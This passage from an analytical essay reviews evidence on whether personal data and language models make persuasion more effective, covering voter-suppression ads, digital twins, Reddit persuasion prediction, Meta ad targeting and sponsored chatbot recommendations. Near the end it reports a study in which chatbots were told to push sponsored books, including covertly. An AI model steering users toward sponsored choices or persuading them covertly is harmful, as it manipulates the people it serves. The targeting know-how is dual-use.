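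How much such a difference matters depends on the campaign's goal. Both effects probably helped Acronym, since a Trump leaner who stays at home may mean one fewer vote for Trump, so it had no reason to drop either group. A nonpartisan organization trying to raise turnout with the same advertisements should have shown them only to Biden leaners. Even that would have been expensive. At Acronym's rate of about $5 per person in the treatment group, each additional Biden leaner who voted would have cost about $1,300.

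The experiment also doesn't show whether the two groups differed in general persuadability (a_i) or in their response to this particular campaign (g_ij). Separating the two requires at least two different messages, and the same campaign targeted everyone in the treatment group. A campaign with only one message doesn't need to separate them, because it can use either kind of difference to decide who should receive the message.

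Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, report much larger differences. About 13,500 Americans used a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers looked for Facebook advertisements that called for a boycott, gave false information about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own party. The sponsors, who included Russia's Internet Research Agency, had not disclosed their campaigns to US regulators. The researchers then matched participants to official records of who had voted.

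The advertisements disproportionately reached nonwhite people in battleground-state counties where minorities were more than half of the voting-age population. That is good evidence that covert campaigns choose whom to target. The effect of that targeting is much harder to determine, because nobody assigned the advertisements at random. Kim and colleagues compared people who had seen them with people who hadn't, after weighting the two groups to match on 35 characteristics. Turnout was 65.89% among those who had seen the advertisements and 67.75% among the others, a difference of 1.86 points. The difference was 7.5 points among nonwhite voters in battleground states and 17.3 points among those who also lived in majority-minority counties.

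These figures are hard to believe as effects of advertising alone. Acronym's 754 advertisements per person lowered turnout among Trump leaners by about 0.3 points. A false voting instruction could do more harm than an ordinary attack, but a more than fiftyfold difference suggests that Facebook showed the advertisements to people who were already less likely to vote, in ways the 35 characteristics missed. Kim and colleagues checked their results using turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen the advertisements, and report that the results passed. But they found no significant difference between people who saw the suppression advertisements and people who saw no political advertisements. They also warn that some subgroup estimates are imprecise.

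The headline estimate of 4.7 million lost votes should also be treated with caution. It is about 1.86% of the voting-age population, so it seems to assume that every adult saw one of the advertisements.

Even if the subgroup effects were real, the choice of audience would not explain all of them. One Russian advertisement came from a page posing as an African American group, told readers that nobody represented Black people, and urged them not to vote. Its makers had chosen both the audience and a message to fit it.

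### What a better user model could gain from selection

The value of selection can be estimated in the same way as the value of tailoring, with people in place of messages. Suppose a campaign contacts only those with the highest predicted persuadability. If persuadability is normally distributed, the average effect per contact is

m + r_a × s_a × i

Here m is the average effect on everyone, s_a is the standard deviation of persuadability, and r_a is the correlation between predicted and actual persuadability. The number i depends only on how selective the campaign is. It is 0 if the campaign contacts everyone, 0.80 for the top half, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. With invented values of 1 point for m and 3 points for s_a, the average effects are:

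| People contacted | r_a = 0.3 | r_a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top half | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top tenth | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Top hundredth | 3.4 | 9.0 |

None of these gains requires any person-by-message variation. Even if tailoring were worthless, a better user model could multiply the effect of each contact.

Even if a perfect model picks the most persuadable tenth of the population, an effect of 6.3 points on them adds up to less than an effect of 1 point on everyone. Selection is most valuable when each contact is expensive, and language models make messages and conversations very cheap. If contact were free, the only reason to leave people out would be that the message might backfire. With the values in the table, about 37% of people would respond negatively. A perfect model that skipped them would raise the total effect by 76%, but a model with an r_a of 0.3 would raise it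 by only 6%. If Coppock is right that people mostly move in the same direction, few would respond negatively and the gain would be even smaller. But attention is still scarce. Campaigns must pay for advertising space, and most voters won't spend ten minutes chatting about politics with a machine.

Field experiments offer limited support for choosing voters by how persuadable they are. Kalla and Broockman reviewed experiments on campaign contact in US general elections and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero. One of the rare exceptions came when campaigns made an unusually large effort to identify persuadable voters and the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions. How much a richer user model would improve on such efforts is unknown. The best targets may even be groups that favor the opponent. A politician often does best by addressing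 these groups in the mathematical model in *Political influence through microtargeting*, but that result depends on assumptions about how voters learn.

A persuader could also use data to choose when to contact someone. Kalla and Broockman found that contact long before an election could change minds, but the change faded before people voted. Aggarwal and colleagues report, as an exploratory finding, that in Acronym's campaign the gap in effects between Biden and Trump leaners was larger for early voting, at 1.0 percentage point, than for turnout overall. Both results concern the timing of whole campaigns. An AI system with access to somebody's messages might plausibly detect when that person had begun to doubt a belief or was about to make a decision, and try to persuade them then, but none of these experiments tested this.

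The largest potential gains may come from selecting people for their influence. Changing one legislator's vote on a close bill can matter more than changing the opinions of thousands of citizens, even if the legislator is no easier to persuade. Campaigns already select people roughly this way when they concentrate on battleground states, which requires knowing only where voters live. A better user model might identify the few officials, donors or journalists who have yet to make an important decision. These experiments also don't show whether an AI system could persuade them, because the participants were mostly ordinary adults answering surveys. Influential people usually know a lot about the issues they decide, and in the contest with elite debaters, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among better-informed listeners.

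## Digital twins: predicting opinions and predicting changes of opinion

A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. A campaign could try a thousand messages on a copy of each voter and send the voter the one that worked best, but only if the twin could accurately predict how each message would change the voter's opinion. Predicting that change is much harder than predicting the opinion itself.

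Suppose Gina and Hal both rate a congestion charge at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gina opposes it because she doubts that it would reduce traffic. Hal opposes it because he expects it to reduce traffic by pricing people like him off the road. Both then read that a similar charge cut traffic by a fifth in another city. Gina's rating rises to 50 and Hal's falls to 30. A user model could have predicted both original ratings exactly without predicting that the same argument would move them in opposite directions.

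Developers can check a prediction of Gina's opinion by asking her, but they can't check a prediction of the argument's effect on her, because they never see the rating she would have given without it. This also means they can't train a user model on the true effect, and the change from her earlier rating is only a rough substitute. In the UK conversations, final ratings varied by about 16 points around what people's starting views predicted. If a message's effects differ between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, even perfect predictions of those effects would correlate at only about 0.18 with the observed changes.

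A model can, by contrast, predict opinions very accurately without any information about effects. Suppose starting opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and there are no random shifts. A model that was given everyone's starting opinion and assumed the message moved everyone equally would predict their final opinions with a correlation of 0.99.

### Accuracy and people's own consistency

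Between 2013 and 2015, Michal Kosinski and other researchers showed that Facebook likes could predict people's personality and politics. Language models can use much richer material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, excluding those that overlapped with the interview.

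People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later. In the original version of the study, the twins scored 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this means the twins were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, not that they got 85% of the answers right. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds twins built from survey answers. The last column of the table divides each score by people's own consistency.

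| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% |
| Own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so a score of 85% is weaker evidence of a close copy of the person than it sounds. The interviews still helped a great deal, making predictions nine percentage points more accurate than those based on demographics alone. The fine-tuned model came within five points of people's own consistency, though it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions.

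Extra detail brought diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Richer information did not improve predictions of how people used real money. In five economic games, the twins with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28).

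### Predictions on new questions

Twins do much worse when the questions are further from the information in their profiles. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions about their personality, thinking, economic preferences and background. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a job, and had their twins answer the same questions.

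The researchers scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer came to the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748 with all the data, 0.746 with demographics only and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The researchers also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question, which shows how well the twins' answers rank people from lowest to highest. It averaged 0.20 with all the data, 0.15 with demographics only and 0.08 with no personal information. Hundreds of extra answers therefore made the twins somewhat better at ranking people, but brought their answers hardly any closer to what each person said.

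The original interview study reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues note that these were calculated across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that most people trust doctors more than politicians. Tailoring messages requires knowing how one person differs from another, so the correlation across people is more relevant to persuaders.

The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation was 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues had more success with Claude Opus 5.5. Their twins with interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64% of the time. Twins built from demographics agreed more with the simulation than with the person. However, the interviews contained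 the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) again reported that twins with low average errors often stayed close to generic expectations, this time on personality questionnaires.

### Average effects of a message

Language models are better at predicting how a message or other treatment will affect people on average. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, then compared the responses across conditions to predict each treatment's effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

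The 2026 *Nature* version of Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* reports that the correlation remained high for studies that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. This overestimate matters little to a persuader who only wants to know which message will work best. But the correlation was lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, which are experiments that compare many treatments at once. Campaigns also choose among many messages with the same aim, so a correlation of 0.85 may be too optimistic for them.

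Training models directly on experimental data can also improve their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions of how people would respond in studies outside the training data.

These advances help a persuader find the best generic message, but they don't raise r. If anything, they make personalization look worse, because a personalized message is then compared with a better generic one.

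Realistic answers are a poor guide to whether a model can accurately predict even average effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used profiles of 59,508 people in 62 countries from an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern or action about climate change. Three small language models predicted each person's answers about as well as two regression models did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the language models' errors in predicting the average effects were about 9 points, twice as large as the regressions'.

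Li and Ji then chose prompts the way a developer without experimental data would, by how well the predictions matched individual answers in the control group. The prompt that matched best made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A different prompt, which told the models to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behavior, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine, but its effect on errors in individual answers was mixed. Across countries, the rank correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in predicted effects was only 0.10. The models were older and cheaper than today's best, whose errors may differ in size. But any developer who can check predictions only against opinions, and not against changes of opinion, still risks choosing the wrong prompt.

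The models also exaggerated the link between belief and behavior. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt. A persuader who relied on such simulations would expect messages that change beliefs to change behavior too, but the petition experiments suggest they often don't.

### Which individuals a treatment will move

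As *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, researchers can ask a twin the same question with and without the treatment and subtract one answer from the other, which they can't do with a person. The difference is a predicted effect for each individual, but researchers can't check it against the real effect because they have only one of the real person's two answers.

Researchers can at least check the average of these predictions against a randomized experiment. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered as each participant would under both conditions of two experiments, one on organ donation and one on green energy. It had about 127,000 characters of information about each person, yet the predicted average effects were substantially biased in both experiments. The twins in Park and colleagues' study ranked the effects of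 five experiments well but exaggerated them by a median factor of almost five, even with the richest profiles.

Digital twins can also predict averages well when their predictions for individuals are useless. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalyzed 12 experiments on decision-making with the Twin-2K-500 participants. In one, people responded differently to the same choice depending on how the researchers framed it. The framing effect was fairly similar for people (0.76 standard deviations) and their twins (0.94). But within each condition, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so a randomly chosen twin would have predicted a person's answer about as well as their own twin did.

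The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. The twins used GPT-4.1-mini, and some of the tasks had little to do with the information in the twins' profiles. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more favorable case, Democrats' and Republicans' views of each other, where a person's party bears directly on the answers. The highest correlation among six models was still only 0.22, from GPT-5.4.

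These correlations measure how well the twins predicted people's answers, not how well they predicted a message's effect on those answers. Someone who gives a high rating after a message might have given one without it, so a high correlation would not show that the twins had predicted who was persuadable. A correlation near zero is more informative, because a twin that can't predict who answers high or low within either condition probably can't predict the difference between a person's answers in the two conditions.

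Tailoring relies on an interaction, in which the effect of one factor (the message) depends on another (the person). When Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. Many interactions in psychology involve two features of the experiment rather than differences between people, so these results only roughly indicate how well GPT-4 would tailor messages.

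Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used digital twins to predict how effective each person would say a message was, but not whether it would change the person's mind.

### Predicting persuasion from posting history

In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University used a more direct sign of persuasion, the delta that marks a changed view on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They worked with 1,676 posts by 1,326 people on the forum, where the Zurich researchers had posted AI-written replies. Every post had at least one reply that earned a delta and at least one that didn't, and every poster had written at least 15 earlier posts or comments on Reddit.

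For each post, the system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a search query about something the post leaves out, such as whether the author puts individual autonomy above collective benefit.
2. A search program finds the author's most relevant earlier posts and comments.
3. A second language model summarizes them in a short profile aimed at the issue in the post.
4. A third language model reads the profile, the post and a reply, and predicts whether the reply changed the author's view.

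Nobody knows in advance what a useful profile looks like, so the researchers had the second model write many versions and trained it to prefer those that led to correct predictions. They trained the query writer similarly, by rewarding searches that found useful records. The next table compares the system's predictions with those made from the post and reply alone.

| Predicting model | F1, no history | F1, with profile | AUC, no history | AUC, with profile |
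|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

F1 combines the share of successful replies that the model identifies with the share of its "yes" predictions that are correct. It can rise just because the model changes how often it predicts "yes". AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen successful reply above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC better measures whether history helps to tell persuasive replies from the rest, and by that measure the improvement is small. For GPT-4o mini, F1 rose but AUC fell slightly. The test set contained only 168 posts by 69 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

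When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B an author's latest 500 posts and comments without selecting or summarizing them, its F1 was 0.26, lower than with no history. Profiles limited to demographics did worse than the trained profiles in every comparison. These results fit the weak-model reading, because a system trained to find what matters for persuasion got more out of the same history than one that collected general facts.

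However, the usefulness scores for the same records barely correlated across the three predicting models, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. If a record contained important information about what persuades its author, it would probably improve the predictions of more than one model. The trained profiles may have worked partly because of quirks in each model, or the scores may have been mostly noise.

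A delta is closer to a real change of view than a rating of persuasiveness, but it is still a public self-report. Post authors may award deltas out of courtesy or for a minor correction, and may change their minds without awarding one. They may also never read some of the replies that the dataset counts as failures. They came to the forum to invite disagreement, so they may be unusually open to it.

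A delta also doesn't measure a reply's effect, because there is no control group. Nobody knows what the author would have thought without the reply, or whether the next reply would have changed their mind just as well. Other users chose what to write and whom to answer, so the replies were not randomly assigned.

Even if every delta marked a real change of view, the improvement could come from predicting which authors award deltas easily. A profile that describes an author as open-minded would help with that prediction, but not with choosing between two replies to that author. In the notation of the four-part split, the improvement may reflect a_i instead of g_ij. Repeating the test only among replies to the same post, with another author's profile as the comparison, would help separate the two.

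### Data that could raise r

None of these studies measured r, the correlation between predicted and actual person-by-message effects. It is probably low for twins built from facts about people, because their answers to new questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's own answers, and predicting an effect requires getting the difference between two answers right. But a low r leaves room for large improvements only if s is large, and we can't tell whether it is from a twin's failures.

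Facts about a person raise r only if somebody has measured how people with those characteristics respond to different messages. Tappin and colleagues had such measurements for their immigration advertisements, and one trait per voter was enough for a large gain. Peng and colleagues' twins had hundreds of facts about each person but no data on how those facts relate to persuasion. The reward model in the UK study was trained on persuasion attempts but could learn little about any one person.

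The most direct data would be a record of many persuasion attempts on the same person, with that person's views before and after each one. Suppose a persuader chooses among ten kinds of argument, and each person responds to each kind in a stable way. If measured changes have random variation of 16 points, as in the UK conversations, and the persuader averages the results for each kind, n attempts per kind give

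r = s / √(s² + 16²/n)

The table shows the gain over the best generic argument if the ten kinds work equally well on average.

| Recorded attempts on each person | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one of each kind) | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

If s is 3, a hundred recorded attempts would yield several times the gain from using personal data in the UK. If s is 1, even a thousand would yield less than a point. A real system could learn faster by combining each person's record with those of similar people, or by choosing arguments whose results would be most informative.

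It could also learn more slowly, because the calculation assumes that people's responses to each kind of argument stay the same. Someone moved by personal stories about immigration may want statistics about taxes, so their responses on one issue would be little help in predicting their responses on the next. An argument may also be less persuasive the second time someone hears it, so a persuader could not simply repeat the ones that worked. Researchers could measure how stable these responses are by running repeated trials on the same people. If these responses vary by issue, r might stay low even with years of recorded conversations.

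## Behavioral targeting in online advertising

Advertising platforms already have something close to the record of past responses that a persuader would need to learn what works on each person. Meta tracks what Facebook and Instagram users click and follow, shows them ads for years, and often learns whether they bought the product. If the weak-model reading is right, personal data should improve persuasion much more in advertising than they did in the laboratory.

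### How a platform decides who sees an ad

Behavioral targeting means using records of what people have done to decide which ads to show them. Most purchases happen outside Meta's apps, so Meta depends on shops to report them. A shop adds a few lines of code, called a pixel, to its website. When somebody buys a pair of shoes there, the pixel sends Meta a record of the sale.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta uses these records. Meta trains a model to predict which users will buy the product, and keeps adjusting the audience as the campaign runs. Before a user sees an ad, the advertisers who want to reach that user compete in an automated auction. The winner depends on how much each advertiser will pay and how likely the user is to do what that advertiser wants. To rank ads, Meta uses a list of 72 numbers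 that summarizes what it knows about each user, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025).

Ads therefore go mostly to people who resemble earlier buyers, but that doesn't mean the ads cause those people to buy. Suppose a shoe shop can advertise to either of two groups of 1,000 people:

| Group | Buyers without the ad | Buyers with the ad | Additional buyers |
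|---|---|---|---|
| Left shoes in their online basket | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Read articles about running | 5 | 15 | 10 |

A platform that counts purchases after an ad will prefer the first group, because 105 of its members see the ad and buy. But 100 of them would have bought anyway, so the ad adds only 5 sales there, half as many as in the second group. Clicks can mislead in the same way, since someone who is about to buy shoes may click on the ad just to reach the shop quickly. Only a comparison with a control group shows how many additional, or incremental, sales the ad caused.

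Detailed data about individuals don't remove the need for a control group. The Marketing Science Institute's *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* summarizes a study of 15 randomized ad experiments at Facebook. The researchers also estimated each ad's effect without the randomization, by statistically adjusting for differences between people who saw the ad and people who didn't. These estimates were too high, and in half of the experiments they were off by a factor of three.

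### Removing purchase data from 70,909 campaigns

In the fall of 2021, Wernerfelt and colleagues spent a week testing what purchase records were worth to advertisers. They ran two experiments inside each of 70,909 live campaigns by advertisers in more than 160 countries. For 5% of a campaign's audience and budget, Meta looked for likely buyers as usual. For another 5%, it looked for people likely to click on the ad, because it can observe clicks without a pixel. In each group, a random 10% of users saw the runner-up in the auction instead of the campaign's ads. The pixels still recorded everyone's purchases, so the researchers could count the additional customers the ads brought in for each group.

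With purchase records, the median campaign gained 26.2 additional customers per $1,000, at a cost of $38.16 each. Optimizing for clicks instead lowered that number by a median of 6.2, which would raise the cost per customer by 31%, to $49.93. About 90% of campaigns would have lost customers by switching. The gap was similar in a one-week follow-up six months later, when the cost of each additional customer would have risen from $112.69 to $154.77, although later ads to the same people may have contributed to the difference.

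The 31% figure combines the median loss with the median campaign's effectiveness. Averages give a smaller figure: the average campaign gained 105.9 additional customers per $1,000 and would have lost 7.5 of them, or about 7%. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer medians because a few extreme campaigns, some probably reflecting faulty pixels, strongly affect the averages. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but could not block it over its findings.

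The experiment also does not measure the total value of personal data, because it changed only the outcome Meta tried to predict, from purchases to clicks. The click-optimized ads still relied on everything Meta had learned from its own apps, and Meta still used pixel data in its predictions. The researchers therefore think their estimate is probably a lower bound on the cost of losing all pixel data.

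Both groups saw ads from the same campaign, so the gain came from choosing who saw the ads rather than tailoring the ads to them. The purchase records helped Meta find people who would buy because of the ad, even though Meta was looking for people who were likely to buy. But about 10% of campaigns would have gained more customers per dollar by optimizing for clicks, perhaps because Meta had been showing their ads to people who were going to buy anyway.

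Additional detail about a person may be worth much less than the most useful facts. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* finds that websites that sell advertising space get most of the value of tracking from a user ID, which lets advertisers recognize the same person again. The person's browsing history adds little. But the paper measures what tracking is worth to websites, which may differ from how much it makes ads more effective.

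### Facebook ads matched to personality

The best-known test of tailoring with real purchases is in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they liked, but not by personality. So the researchers used a database of Likes and personality scores to find pages that were especially popular with one type of person. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, while those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

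The first experiment advertised a beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, of whom 390 made a purchase. The second advertised a crossword app to about 84,000 people and led to 500 installs. In each, the researchers wrote some ads for people high in a personality trait and others for people low in it, then showed both kinds to both groups. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

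| Audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |

Overall, matched ads raised the odds of a purchase by 54% and the odds of an install by 31% compared with mismatched ads. The paper bases its claim of "up to 50% more purchases" on these figures. Neither experiment included a generic ad for comparison.

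The table does allow a comparison with the best single ad. The beauty retailer could have shown everyone the introverts' ad, for an average of 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people. Matching gave 15.1, a gain of 11%. That gain comes entirely from extraverts, and their preference for the extraverts' ad could be due to chance (P is about 0.09 by a rough calculation). For the crossword app, the ad for people low in openness did better in both audiences. Its advantage depended strongly on personality and was only slight among people high in openness, but showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching.

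In their third experiment, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored ad for a puzzle game with the company's standard one. They showed the ads to fans of similar games, who turned out to be introverted. The standard ad began "Ready? FIRE!" and the tailored one "Phew! Hard day?" The tailored ad raised the odds of a click by 30% and of an install by 15%. But everyone in the experiment belonged to the same audience, so the tailored ad may have appealed more to people in general, introverted or not. The researchers report further evidence that general appeal was not the only reason for its success.

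"Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion" describes its results as a conservative estimate, because each person's personality was judged from a single Like rather than their whole history. A single Like is certainly a crude profile, and on this reading a better one would produce a larger effect. But for the crossword app, a more accurate measure of openness would help only if it identified people who really did respond better to the other ad.

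### The dispute over divergent delivery

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences and the ads, but Facebook's algorithm decided which members of each audience saw which ad. Two ads with the same intended audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2021) use mathematical analysis and simulations to show that this can make the worse ad look better. Suppose an app maker tests two ads on the same audience, and the platform predicts that puzzle fans will respond to ad B:

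| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Installs among puzzle fans | 5% | 4% |
| Installs among everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| Puzzle fans as a share of viewers | 20% | 80% |
| Installs overall | 2.6% | 3.4% |

Ad A works better on both kinds of people, but ad B gets more installs because more of its viewers are puzzle fans. Researchers therefore can't use the result to tell which ad is more persuasive. It is still useful to a company that only wants to know which ad will bring in more customers on that platform, and the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises such companies to keep testing this way.

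In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies, but argued that they probably didn't explain the team's own results. The effects in the first two experiments persisted after the team controlled for age and, in the crossword app experiment, gender. But those controls can't rule out differences in the many other characteristics Facebook has data on.

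The bias could also have raised or lowered the estimated benefit of matching. If the algorithm found especially keen shoppers for the matching ads, the benefit would look larger than it was. But when it had to show an extraverts' ad to an introverted audience, it may have picked the least introverted members, which would make the mismatch look less harmful than it was. The objection makes the 2017 estimates less certain but doesn't show that they are too high.

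Burtch and colleagues have since measured how common divergent delivery is in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare versions of a campaign without a control group. In 22% of comparisons, the viewers of two versions differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation on a characteristic such as age or one of the 72 numbers in Meta's user summaries. In 3,204 tests with control groups that saw no ad from the campaign, the share was 0.16%. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, stress that A/B tests are meant to reflect normal delivery. They found no sign of divergent delivery when advertisers kept all the campaign settings the same, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria.

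Wernerfelt and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each delivery method its own control group. The two methods reached different people, but the researchers wanted to test that difference.

### Ads written by language models

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tailoring ads with language models helps when Meta's algorithm controls who sees them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote ads for newspaper articles, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring ones for a single article. They ran separate tests in the UK with women, men, people aged 18–24 and people aged 55 or over. The models tailored the ads by changing the language, adding themes that might interest the group or emphasizing relevant parts of the article. The table shows how many of the people reached liked, shared, saved or otherwise engaged with each ad.

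| Audience | Generic | Tailored language | Added themes | Changed emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 or over | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

None of the three methods had a significant effect overall, though tailored language significantly reduced engagement among older people. The null result is not very precise. Averaged over the four audiences, engagement was about 1.5 percentage points higher for tailored ads than for generic ones, with a rough interval of −0.4 to +3.3. The upper end would be a sixth more engagement than the generic ads received. The study also used Meta's A/B tool, so divergent delivery may have affected the comparison, and people can share a travel ad without being persuaded by it.

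Tailoring had a clearer effect on who saw the ads. El Fraihi and colleagues ran more campaigns without specifying an audience, so Meta's algorithm chose the viewers. When the ad was only a picture, 62.7% of viewers were men. Adding text tailored to women lowered that share to 54.4%. One of the ads written for young people raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%, but two of the three written for older people reduced theirs from 14% to about 8%. Tailoring the wording may therefore change an ad's audience without making the ad more persuasive, and the ad may even reach fewer of the people it was written for.

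*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's personality-based ads only matched human-written ones, while its ads based on general principles of persuasion beat them. In the first of two studies, 400 people chose among one-line phone ads written for people high in openness or neuroticism. GPT-3.5's ads received 51.1% of the choices, and human-written ads from earlier research received 48.9%. In the second, 800 people chose between human and AI ads that used expert authority, popularity, rational argument or scarcity. The AI ads were chosen 59.1% of the time, with the largest lead for authority and almost none for scarcity.

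The two studies don't show that general principles work better than personalization. Both mainly tested AI against humans, and neither compared a personalized ad with a generic one. Meguellati and colleagues also say that the two studies' results can't be compared directly. The second study used GPT-5 and other recent models, added AI-generated pictures, and measured preferences between different pairs of ads.

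The first study found that people high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness ad higher than other people did. Their stated interest in buying the phone averaged 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 for the others. But open people may be more interested in any new phone. People high in neuroticism rated the neuroticism ad slightly lower than others did, though the difference was not significant.

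### Ads inside chatbots

Technology companies have begun to experiment with sponsored content in chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

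| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First among the chatbot's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

This is a large effect on a real choice, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary what the chatbot knew about people. It could use whatever participants said about books in every chat condition, so the results don't show how much of the effect depended on that information. The sponsored list was also long enough that it probably contained something to suit most readers. A chatbot could sell a sponsored thriller to someone who wanted a thriller without changing that person's taste.

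The chatbot changed which book people chose more than how much they wanted one. When participants could trade their book for $1, 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people.

This kind of steering may also be fragile. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models, although the study included no human shoppers.

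### Existing wants and changed minds

The ads in the Meta experiments caused additional customers to buy, but someone who already wants running shoes can respond to an ad without changing their mind. The experiments don't show how many of the additional customers already wanted what they bought. Using purchase records to target ads increased sales without anyone writing different ads for different people.

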